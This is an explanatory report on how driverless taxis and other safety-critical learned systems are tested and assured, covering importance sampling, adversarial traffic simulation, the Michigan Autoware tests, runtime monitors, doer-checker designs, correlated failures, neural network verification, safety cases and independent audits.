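The correction works only for events that the test can produce. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) state in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that q(x) must be above zero for every run that could end in a crash. Suppose a car has two faults, each of which causes one crash per 2 million runs in ordinary traffic. The test makes crashes from one fault 10,000 times as common but never produces crashes from the other. The estimate then settles at 0.5 crashes per million runs, half the true rate, and further runs make it look more precise without correcting it.

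Giving the second kind of crash a very small probability in the test barely helps. If the test produces it half as often as ordinary traffic does, the estimate is correct on average, but 9,600 runs have only a 0.24% chance of including one. Nearly every team that ran the test would report about half the true crash rate, and the rare team that saw such a crash would report about 200 times the true rate.

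Arief, Bai and colleagues warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that standard statistical checks can miss such an underestimate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to find every cluster of dangerous cases and sample around each. But testers who treat the driving software as a black box cannot easily tell whether they have found them all.

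Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the crash rate instead of the rate itself. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the dangerous cases, though the boundary also encloses some harmless ones. Counting every case inside the boundary as a crash gives a limit that may be higher than the true rate but should not be lower. Their guarantee that no dangerous case lies outside the boundary depends on the assumption that if a case leads to a crash, every more extreme case does too. Driving software that passes a hard case but fails an easier one violates this assumption.

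### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Early work applied importance sampling to single manoeuvres. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), for example, covers a car changing lanes in front of the tested one. A longer drive among many vehicles is much harder to test this way, because the importance weights multiply over thousands of steps.

Feng and colleagues kept the weights under control by rarely changing how the surrounding cars behave. In their simulator, these cars drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that selected cars make a dangerous move at selected moments. A neural network learns by trial and error when to increase the chance of such a move. Almost every moment of driving is harmless, so the network has little to learn from. In one experiment, they discarded the 99.3% of time steps that were not close to a crash. The network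 then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million test drives of 400 metres each in ordinary traffic. In the trained traffic it took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, so this reduction was only about a tenth of the ideal, presumably because the weights were unequal. For 25-kilometre trips, the number of tests fell by a factor of about 940.

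The experiments also showed the underestimation problem. When the network learned from data generated by its own latest version, the simulated cars crashed more and more often, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

They then drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks among virtual cars, using the open-source driving system Autoware. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 156 drives on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. With ordinary traffic in the same simulator, it would have taken more than 20 million on each. The study shows that the method gives the same answer as much longer simulations, but not that the simulations match public roads. It varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left out conditions such as weather.

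### The Michigan tests of October 2026

Several of the same researchers have since turned the method into two tests that outsiders can run without knowing how a car's software works. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they applied both to a newer version of Autoware.

The competency test resembles a driving examination and covers 14 skills. Autoware passed six of them. It coped with cut-ins, followed another car, avoided a car drifting over from the next lane, dealt with a stopped car partly blocking its lane, gave way to pedestrians at a crosswalk and obeyed a traffic light. It failed the other eight:

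| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| An oncoming car drifts into the lane | 71% |
| Another car turns left | 56% |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 32% |
| Autoware enters a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turns right | 3% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 3% |

The testers chose many difficult cases, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. Even when Autoware passed, it was often too careful. In 79% of the cut-in runs, its first reaction fell into the most cautious of five categories.

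The driving test measures a crash rate. The car drives laps of a simulated Mcity, the university's test track, in good daytime weather with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The simulated drivers around it copy recorded human behaviour, including mistakes such as overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. At each moment, the simulator calculates which surrounding car is most likely to cause a crash and makes that car's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. It then weights each crash to correct for this increase.

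Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated one crash every 332 miles. The average human driver in Michigan has one every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high.

Liu and colleagues checked the simulated traffic against real crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021, and the mix of crash types was similar. This close match is to be expected, because the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the frequency of each human error to bring the simulated crashes closer to real statistics. Crash records not used in the adjustment would be a stronger check. The test also depends on how people behave around a driverless car, but the records only show how people crash into one another.

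The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so the crash rate leaves out any crash caused by failing to detect them.

At one crash per 332 miles, Autoware would crash 96 times in about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, so the testers hardly needed importance sampling. A car as safe as the average human driver would need 32 million miles to crash as often, so importance sampling would matter much more. It could also miss more, because the simulator uses a model of a human driver to predict which manoeuvres will cause a crash. If a car has a fault that people do not share, the simulator may not make the situations that trigger it any more common.

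Results from different simulators are hard to compare. The 2023 study also tested Autoware at Mcity, and its figures imply only about 1.4 crashes per million test drives in ordinary traffic. Both the software and the simulated traffic had changed by 2026, and the two studies do not show how much each change contributed to the large difference in crash rates.

The driving test was more clearly successful at finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze when another car edged in at a particular position. Its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its software for predicting other cars' movements ignored traffic lights.

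Trials on the real track were small. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 faced a robot platform carrying a dummy car or a dummy child. It passed all five cases of a car turning left and all five of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if these had been random samples, ten passes would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 26%. A Lincoln running Autoware also drove several laps among virtual cars and crashed in various ways, as in the simulator. Liu and colleagues present these trials as a demonstration that the tests work with real cars, not as an assessment of either system.

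### Crashes that a careful driver could have avoided

A simulator that rewards its traffic for causing crashes may produce many crashes that no driver could prevent. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 crashes from one such tool. The analysis found that the other vehicles were to blame for 151 of them. Engineers who tried to fix the tested car after each of the 192 crashes would waste most of their time.

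Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated cars to cause crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. They attribute a crash to the tested system if a mathematical model of a careful and competent driver, taken from a United Nations regulation on automated driving, would have braked in time in the same situation. In city traffic, 88.7% of the crashes met this test, about twice the share for the best rival method.

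The share depends on the choice of model. Two other models of safe driving gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three. At German roundabouts, the main model could have avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. It responds mainly by braking, which may be less useful when cars approach from the side.

Removing unavoidable crashes helps testers find faults, but would distort a comparison with human crash rates, which include crashes that other drivers caused. A car may also be partly to blame for a crash in which it had right of way. In the Michigan test, Autoware had several crashes because it did not slow down for cars that were obviously about to force their way into a roundabout.

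### Scenario tests compared with mileage

Zhao and colleagues find that neither scenario testing nor driving or simulating ordinary miles always produces the safer car, although scenario testing seems more efficient. They adapt a model that Frankl and colleagues used to reach a similar conclusion about debug and operational testing. They treat mileage as a random sequence of scenarios and assume that repairs always work.

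Suppose a team can afford 1,000 tests. It can draw them at random from ordinary driving, or divide driving into 100 kinds of scenario and test each kind ten times. The car has one fault, which makes it fail in 1% of the cases of a single kind. The better method then depends on how common that kind is:

| Share of driving that is of this kind | Chance that random tests find the fault | Chance that scenario tests find it |
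|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 10% |

Scenario tests are better than ordinary driving at finding a fault that appears only in a rare situation, because ordinary driving seldom reaches that situation. They are worse when the situation is common, because the team spends 990 of its 1,000 scenario tests on other situations. The common fault also matters more, since it causes 100 times as many failures in use as the rare one. If a fault can appear in every kind of scenario, scenario tests are better only if they are harder than ordinary driving in a way that exposes the fault more often.

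Scenario tests are often quicker to run than random ones, because they simulate the few seconds of a cut-in and skip the much longer uneventful driving between cut-ins. A team may therefore be able to run many more of them in the same time, a difference the table does not include.

Zhao and colleagues also object that scenario testing lacks a good rule for when to stop, since coverage does not measure residual risk. They think the rule should depend on how much of that risk the assessors will accept. Importance sampling can support such a rule if the team stops only when the upper limit of its estimate is below an acceptable rate. Feng and colleagues instead stopped when the margin of error fell to 30%, which shows that the estimate is fairly precise but not that the car is safe.

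### How closely a simulator matches the road

Every rate from a simulator also depends on the simulator's fidelity, or how closely its results match the real world. Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring fidelity by running comparable scenarios in the simulator and the real world, then comparing the failure rates. Their standard requires the two estimates to differ by less than a chosen amount, with a chosen level of confidence.

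In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator. It produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, which just meets the 95% requirement.

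The team can now run the simulator 50,000 times and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a range of about 2.7% to 3.0%. That range applies only to the near-miss rate in the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are consistent with a rate on the road of about 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulated runs cannot narrow that range.

The comparison is much less useful for crashes. If a car crashes in one scenario per million, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator that never produces crashes would match them perfectly. Two rates can also be similar when the failures behind them differ. For example, a simulator might exaggerate trouble at junctions and miss trouble in roadworks, so that the errors cancel out. Zhao and colleagues also point out that missing a real hazard could be catastrophic, whereas simulating a failure that never happens on the road is tolerable.

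They recommend repeating the comparison as real data accumulate after release. Data from a large fleet would make the comparison much more informative. For example, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be enough to check a simulator's predicted injury rate to within about 15%, but not its prediction of deaths.

Improving fidelity is becoming more urgent as more driving systems learn to steer directly from camera images. Testing such a system requires a simulator that produces realistic images and sensor readings, whereas the Michigan researchers could give Autoware a list of where the other cars were. Liu and colleagues see promise in world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings to generate how a scene will develop. They add that simulating human drivers accurately over long periods is still a major challenge. Importance sampling also makes rare emergencies more common in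 tests, and a learned simulator is likely to be least accurate in those situations because it has few recordings of them to learn from.

Companies can avoid artificial images by replaying recorded sensor data to new software. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this can replace a new round of road tests after a software update if the developer has validated the replay. Replay is harder to use if the company changes a sensor or moves it to another part of the car. They conclude that none of the ten methods they reviewed can fully replace road testing.

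### Simulated patients

Importance sampling also works for hospital records. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 100 had sepsis. A tester could examine all 100 but only one in ten of the other 9,900, counting each sampled patient without sepsis as 10. The alarm would sound for 90 patients with sepsis and about 99 without, who count as 990. The positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 1,080, or 8.3%, the same as before, but the tester has examined 1,090 records instead of 10,000.

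Hospital records do not include combinations of illnesses that the hospital has never seen, or show how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. To test these cases, testers need simulated patients, which are harder to build than simulated traffic. The laws of motion determine fairly exactly what happens when a car brakes half a second late, but no comparable laws predict how an infection will develop in an 80-year-old with kidney disease, or when a busy doctor will order a blood culture. Testers also cannot calculate the weights without a good estimate of how common each simulated patient is in real life.

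In Bean and colleagues' chatbot experiment, simulated patients named a relevant condition at least 26 percentage points more often than real users did, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how well real users would do. Reweighting the scenarios would not have reliably corrected the error, because simulated and real people behaved differently in the same scenarios.

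Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults. If a chatbot gives one of them dangerous advice, its developers have something to fix, however rare such patients are.

Feng and colleagues have so far applied their method to cars, but Feng hoped it would also help test medical robots (Michigan Engineering, 2023). A surgical robot would be a more natural next step than a sepsis alarm because much of its work is physical movement, which a simulator can calculate. However, the simulator would also have to predict how living tissue responds.

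## Operating limits, backup systems and safety cases

Engineers can reduce how much testing a system needs by limiting the conditions in which it operates. In the earlier example, 20 conditions with four values each gave 1.1 trillion combinations. If the company runs its taxis only where each condition has two possible values, such as a dry or a slightly wet road, about a million combinations remain, and a simulator running one test a second can cover them in 12 days instead of 35,000 years.

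Narrower operating limits let the company do all its test miles in the conditions where the taxi will operate, leaving out snow and country roads, for example. The test still requires as many failure-free miles, because that number depends only on the failure rate and the confidence level.

In November 2026, Waymo had no software fix for closed freeway lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways. That limit was easy to enforce because a map shows which roads are freeways. Banning the cars from construction zones would have been much harder, because a car has to recognise a construction zone to stay out of it, and failure to recognise them was part of the original problem.

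### Noticing that a system has left its limits

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation. Even a limit such as "central Phoenix, dry roads, daylight" therefore allows many situations that the developers never considered.

A learned model also has its own limits, which depend on its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that the model only approximates the permitted conditions and covers parts of them badly. A self-driving taxi can be in a permitted city on a clear day and still meet something unlike anything in its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, reports that engineers have trouble even defining these limits.

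Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists several places where monitoring software can check for problems: the model's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the whole system. For a self-driving taxi, the warning signs might be a dirty camera, an unusual pattern of neuron outputs, a pedestrian who seems to move at 80 km/h, or a car that has drifted out of its lane.

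All of these checks raise false alarms. Suppose a taxi checks itself once a minute and meets conditions it cannot handle in one minute out of 10,000. If its detector catches 99% of those minutes but also reacts in one out of every 1,000 ordinary minutes, it will cause about ten unnecessary reactions for each justified one. False alarms do less harm if the car reacts mildly. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which the monitor detects that the car is approaching a limit and restricts how it drives before its driving becomes unsafe.

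A hospital can easily restrict a sepsis alarm to adults on certain wards, because the records give each patient's age and ward. Gradual changes are harder to notice, because each patient's data may still look ordinary after the laboratory replaces its equipment or doctors start ordering blood cultures earlier. The pneumonia network that lost accuracy in Indiana was given ordinary chest X-rays there. Strict limits also burden patients. In Thailand, patients had to make extra journeys when the eye-screening software rejected an image.

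### A driver, a checker and a safe stop

Another way to reduce the burden on testing is to divide the work among three parts, which engineers call the doer, the checker and the fallback. Suppose a van brakes hard in front of the taxi. The doer, which contains the learned software, proposes a path around the van, and the checker calculates whether that path leaves enough room. If it does, the path goes to the steering and brakes. If not, a selector discards it and hands control to the fallback, which stops the taxi.

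As long as the checker and the fallback work, a mistake by the doer should not hurt anyone, so engineers can concentrate their strictest methods on a small part of the software. Applying those methods more widely would be hard to afford. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reports that NASA's flight software has cost over $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for ordinary software. Proving that an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines was correct took 25 to 30 person-years.

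The Boeing 777 has a similar design. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within limits that the simpler design can handle. The system has to switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover. A taxi travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop, so a checker that first intervenes 20 metres from an obstacle is too late.

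This design is harder to apply to a taxi, because the checker has to know where the obstacles are. If it uses the doer's list of objects, a pedestrian whom the doer missed is missing from the check as well. If it has its own vision software, it becomes too complex to verify. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional checker cannot be simple enough to verify, catch most dangers and also avoid needless braking. In snow, for example, lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes. A simple checker that brakes when 10% of the readings show something close may still miss a motorcycle, while one that waits for 90% will miss much more. (A low threshold also makes the car brake for snow on an empty road.)

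Their solution is to make the doer supply evidence that the path is clear. The doer selects lidar readings that reached a distant point without hitting anything, and the lidar unit signs them so that the doer cannot invent them. The checker only has to confirm that these readings cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. It doesn't need to recognise snowflakes, because the doer has left those readings out. The sensors and brakes still have to work, and the evidence concerns only physical obstacles, so an empty lane closed off by a row of cones would pass the check.

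The engineering blog Safe Autonomy suggests testing any such design by imagining that the doer knows every detail of the car and is trying to cause as much harm as possible. If the doer could succeed, it needs the same strict treatment as the checker. A design fails this test if the doer can overrule the checker, an arrangement that Safe Autonomy (2019) describes as a tempting way to make a cautious car less restrictive. Waymo's checking layer is AI-based, so engineers probably cannot verify it as they would a small conventional program.

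Stopping can be dangerous too, for instance in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites evidence that safety after a fault depends on when and how the car stops. The sepsis alarm has no equivalent of a safe stop. If it fails, patients depend on the ordinary attention of doctors and nurses, which protects them only if the staff have not come to rely on the alarm.

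### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the doer proposes something dangerous in one situation out of 10,000 and the checker misses one danger in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught danger in 10 million situations. Testers would need about 30,000 failure-free cases to support the doer's rate and 3,000 to support the checker's, but 30 million to test the combined rate directly.

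The multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(doer fails) × P(checker fails, given that the doer has failed).

In the following invented example, both parts work perfectly in clear weather and have trouble only in fog:

| Weather | Share of situations | Doer fails | Checker fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | Never | Never | Never |
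| Fog | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The doer and the checker each fail at the same overall rate as before, but the rate at which they fail together is 100 times the product of their separate rates.

Butler and Finelli, who showed how long aircraft software would need to be tested, also examined whether redundancy could make such long testing unnecessary. They imagined three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

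Testing cannot show whether versions fail independently when failures are this rare. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then expect a joint failure only about once in 10 billion hours.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using programs that fail more often. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. The versions were reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two versions failed together, about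 ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently.

Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together even once. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

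Knight and Leveson's tables also make it possible to calculate how much a second version helped on average:

| Average over all versions or pairs | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version fails | 702 |
| Both versions of a pair fail, if independent | 0.4 |
| Both versions of a pair fail, as observed | 13 |

Joint failures were about 54 times rarer than single ones, so redundancy was worthwhile, but they would have been nearly 2,000 times rarer if the programs had failed independently. The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so these figures do not apply to a self-driving taxi. The causes may well apply, because a doer and a checker with the same sensors or training data can easily have trouble in the same situations.

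The experiment is relevant again. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of a program with language models, which have made programs much cheaper to write. Versions from the same model may share even more mistakes than versions from different students.

Using a different kind of technology for the backup is a better way to avoid faults shared with the main system. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The reactor's protection software is backed up by a simpler hardware system. The software was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one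 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because of the backup. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 test demands without a failure, instead of about 46,000. Tests done after the reactor was licensed supported the one-in-1,000 figure.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input in a given range. For a neural network, the simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Suppose a network's score for "pedestrian" is 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The score then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If a similar calculation shows that the score for "no pedestrian" never exceeds 0.45, the network outputs "pedestrian" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

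In a large network, these ranges widen with each layer until they are too wide to prove anything. Verifiers then split the problem into smaller cases and check each one, which can take a very long time.

An annual competition shows how far the method has come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on 25 sets of problems, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, on 30. The networks in 2026 varied greatly in size:

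| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG16, an older classifier for full-size photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The 2025 competition also included VGG16. Its size makes the method look more powerful than it is, because some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change.

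The winning verifier in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But verifiers are programs and have faults too. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an unfinished newcomer.

Most image problems involve checking whether a network keeps its answer when every pixel changes slightly. Even this is hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to make such proofs easier. It labelled 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for only 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

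Such a proof does not show that a car will drive safely. It covers only small changes to one photograph, and the next photograph needs a new proof. Snow on a lane marking or a branch across a sign changes some pixels far more than the proof allows. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements instead, but some of these are only a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a taxi at 15 metres per second travels in less than a millionth of a second. Even if the label is correct, the planning software may not brake.

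Proofs are more useful where the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the position and speed of another aircraft, because engineers can then state a requirement for a whole range of situations. Some of the competition's control problems have two to six inputs and require a proof that holds for every state within fixed bounds. A small checker in a taxi could be suitable for this kind of proof, but the proof would still assume that the sensors had measured the distances correctly.

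### A safety case for one claim

None of these methods is enough by itself, and Sifakis concludes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee at most one failure in 100 million hours. Companies therefore combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

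Here is an invented safety case for a single claim about a driverless taxi:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi enters a closed lane at fewer than one freeway closure in 1,000 |
| Context | One software version, on the freeways around Phoenix |
| Argument | The taxi recognises closures in time and plans a path that avoids them |
| Evidence | No entries in 3,000 simulated closures, drawn at random from a year of road records |
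| Reason to trust the evidence | The taxi behaved the same way at 100 closures on a test track and in the simulator |
| Possible defeater | Road crews have since started to arrange their cones differently |

The 3,000 closures support the claim with 95% confidence if they represent the closures the taxi will meet. A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. The one in the table means the old records can no longer be assumed to represent today's roads, though it does not show that the taxi is unsafe. Hawkins calls this undercutting. The company could respond by collecting recordings of the new arrangement and repeating the test.

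Other evidence directly contradicts a claim, which Hawkins calls a rebuttal. For example, the closed-lane entries of autumn 2026 would rebut a claim that Waymo's June update had ended the problem. They might not rebut the numerical claim in the table, because that depends on how many closures the cars met.

A company also has to be careful when it uses one claim to support another. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a part fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and to be cautious claims only one in 1,000 for the whole car's safety case. Bishop and colleagues show that this is not necessarily cautious. If x is the doubt and y the claimed failure rate, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as

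x + y − xy,

which here is about one in 100. The 1% of doubt accounts for nearly all of it, since the assessor has not ruled out that the part always fails. A long record of operation without failures would reduce this figure.

Medical devices can have safety cases too. Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. He starts with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and defines which pump, what counts as routine and what "adequately safe" means. He then divides the claim by hazard, into separate claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

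Machine learning needs a further argument about how developers built the model. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for learned components, organises this argument into six stages. For the sepsis alarm, they might look like this:

- **Scope:** the hospital states what the alarm does and what nurses and doctors do in response.
- **Safety requirements:** it sets the share of septic patients the alarm must catch before staff suspect an infection.
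- **Data:** the developers check whether the records leave out septic patients whom nobody cultured or treated.
- **Training:** they explain their choice of model and inputs, including whether antibiotic orders are among them.
- **Verification:** they test the requirements on patients who played no part in training.
- **Deployment:** they show that the alarm still works with the hospital's live data, and plan for days when laboratory results arrive late.

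### What the technical standards ask for

Several published standards tell car makers what such evidence should contain. Salako and Muhammad summarise four of them. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

| Standard | What it asks for | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of hazards from faulty electrical and electronic systems, including tests of individual software parts | A computer fault stops the brakes from responding |
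| ISO 21448 | Control of hazards that arise although nothing is broken, because the design is not good enough | Low sun blinds a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A convincing safety argument for AI components, extending the two standards above | The training data contain few closures at night |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | A structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims for autonomous functions | The case relies on records from before the cones changed |

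Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. The combined rating determines how strict the development and checking must be. The third factor is hard to apply to a driverless taxi, because nobody in the car can take over. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*).

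### The danger of a one-sided argument

People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that reviewers have the same bias and that detailed rules based on past experience are preferable. Hobbs reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

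Both sides of the debate over safety cases cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The official report called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Hawkins quotes the report's finding that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. These readings can both be right, because a bad safety case can hide dangers that a good one would reveal. However, the accident does not show how often companies produce good ones.

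Leveson also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* singles out this claim as the reason her paper attracted attention. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because dangerous industries often adopted them after a disaster and might have had more accidents anyway.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that companies always wait until the end of development to write safety cases, but agree that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hawkins proposes that engineers stop after each step of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong, while they can still change the design. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise recommends a systematic search for such reasons, called defeaters,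 because AI developers may be more interested in showing that their system is safe than in finding out whether it is.

The search for objections can also be biased. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that it takes a lot of work and depends on the judgement and creativity of analysts, who are prone to the same bias. They may list objections that are easy to answer, making the case look stronger than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each objection's possible impact, the assumptions behind it, and why the analysts included or dismissed it, so that reviewers can check their reasoning.

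Detailed rules would leave companies less room for one-sided argument, but regulators need experience to write them, and they have little with driving software trained on data. Even with a rule that is easy to write, such as one that cars must stay out of closed lanes, the company would need evidence that its cars obey it, and someone would have to judge that evidence.

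## Independent review before and after release

A company that writes its own safety case also chooses the evidence for it. Independent reviewers can look for gaps in that evidence, ask for more data and sometimes keep the product off the market. They cannot make up for missing tests, because they need as many failure-free miles or patients as the company does to support a claim that the failure rate is low.

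### Shneiderman's proposal and the audit scheme

In November 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that outsiders should oversee algorithms that can do serious harm. He wanted them to review an algorithm before release, monitor it in use and investigate when it fails.

Shneiderman modelled each kind of oversight on an existing institution. In the Science Friday interview *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared review before release to a zoning board that checks the plans of a house before anyone builds it. In the slides for *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), he based monitoring on the Federal Reserve, which supervises US banks, and the investigation of failures on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. According to the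 slides, how much such a body can achieve depends on its independence and its power to demand evidence and enforce recommendations.

US agencies already do some of this work for driverless taxis and medical devices:

| Review | Who does it | What they see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, before release | Some states, such as California | The company's permit application and test record | They can refuse, restrict or suspend the permit |
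| Taxi, in use | NHTSA | Crash reports and any records it demands | Recalls and fines |
| Taxi, after an accident | NTSB | Recordings, wreckage and witnesses | Evidence, but no changes |
| Medical device, before release | FDA | The manufacturer's description and test results | It can keep the device off the market |
| Medical device, in use | FDA | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Recalls |

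No US body investigates medical accidents as the NTSB investigates crashes.

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues turned the proposal into an audit scheme. Before release, a company would assess the risks of its system. Once in use, the system would keep an audit trail, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, covering near misses as well as accidents. A medical device, for example, would record every keypress with the time and the device's sensor readings. Auditors would also check that the system follows the rules of each place and industry where it operates.

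Falco and colleagues expect insurers, courts and government agencies to enforce the scheme. An insurer could refuse to cover a taxi fleet without an audit trail, because it needs to know who caused an accident. In their example, a garage disturbs a car's sensors while repairing a flat tyre, and the car later crashes. Without records of both the repair and the sensor readings, nobody can tell whether the garage or the software was at fault.

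Under the audit rules, a company would either comply or not. This works for requirements such as recording the car's sensor data. But safety is a matter of degree, so someone would have to choose an acceptable failure rate and a confidence level before an auditor could give a yes or no answer.

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

No federal agency tests a driverless car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. A company needs an exemption only if its car does not meet those standards. Amazon's Zoox received an exemption in the summer of 2026, according to the technology blog Techdirt, and by September NHTSA was investigating Tesla, which had put its Cybercab taxis on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.

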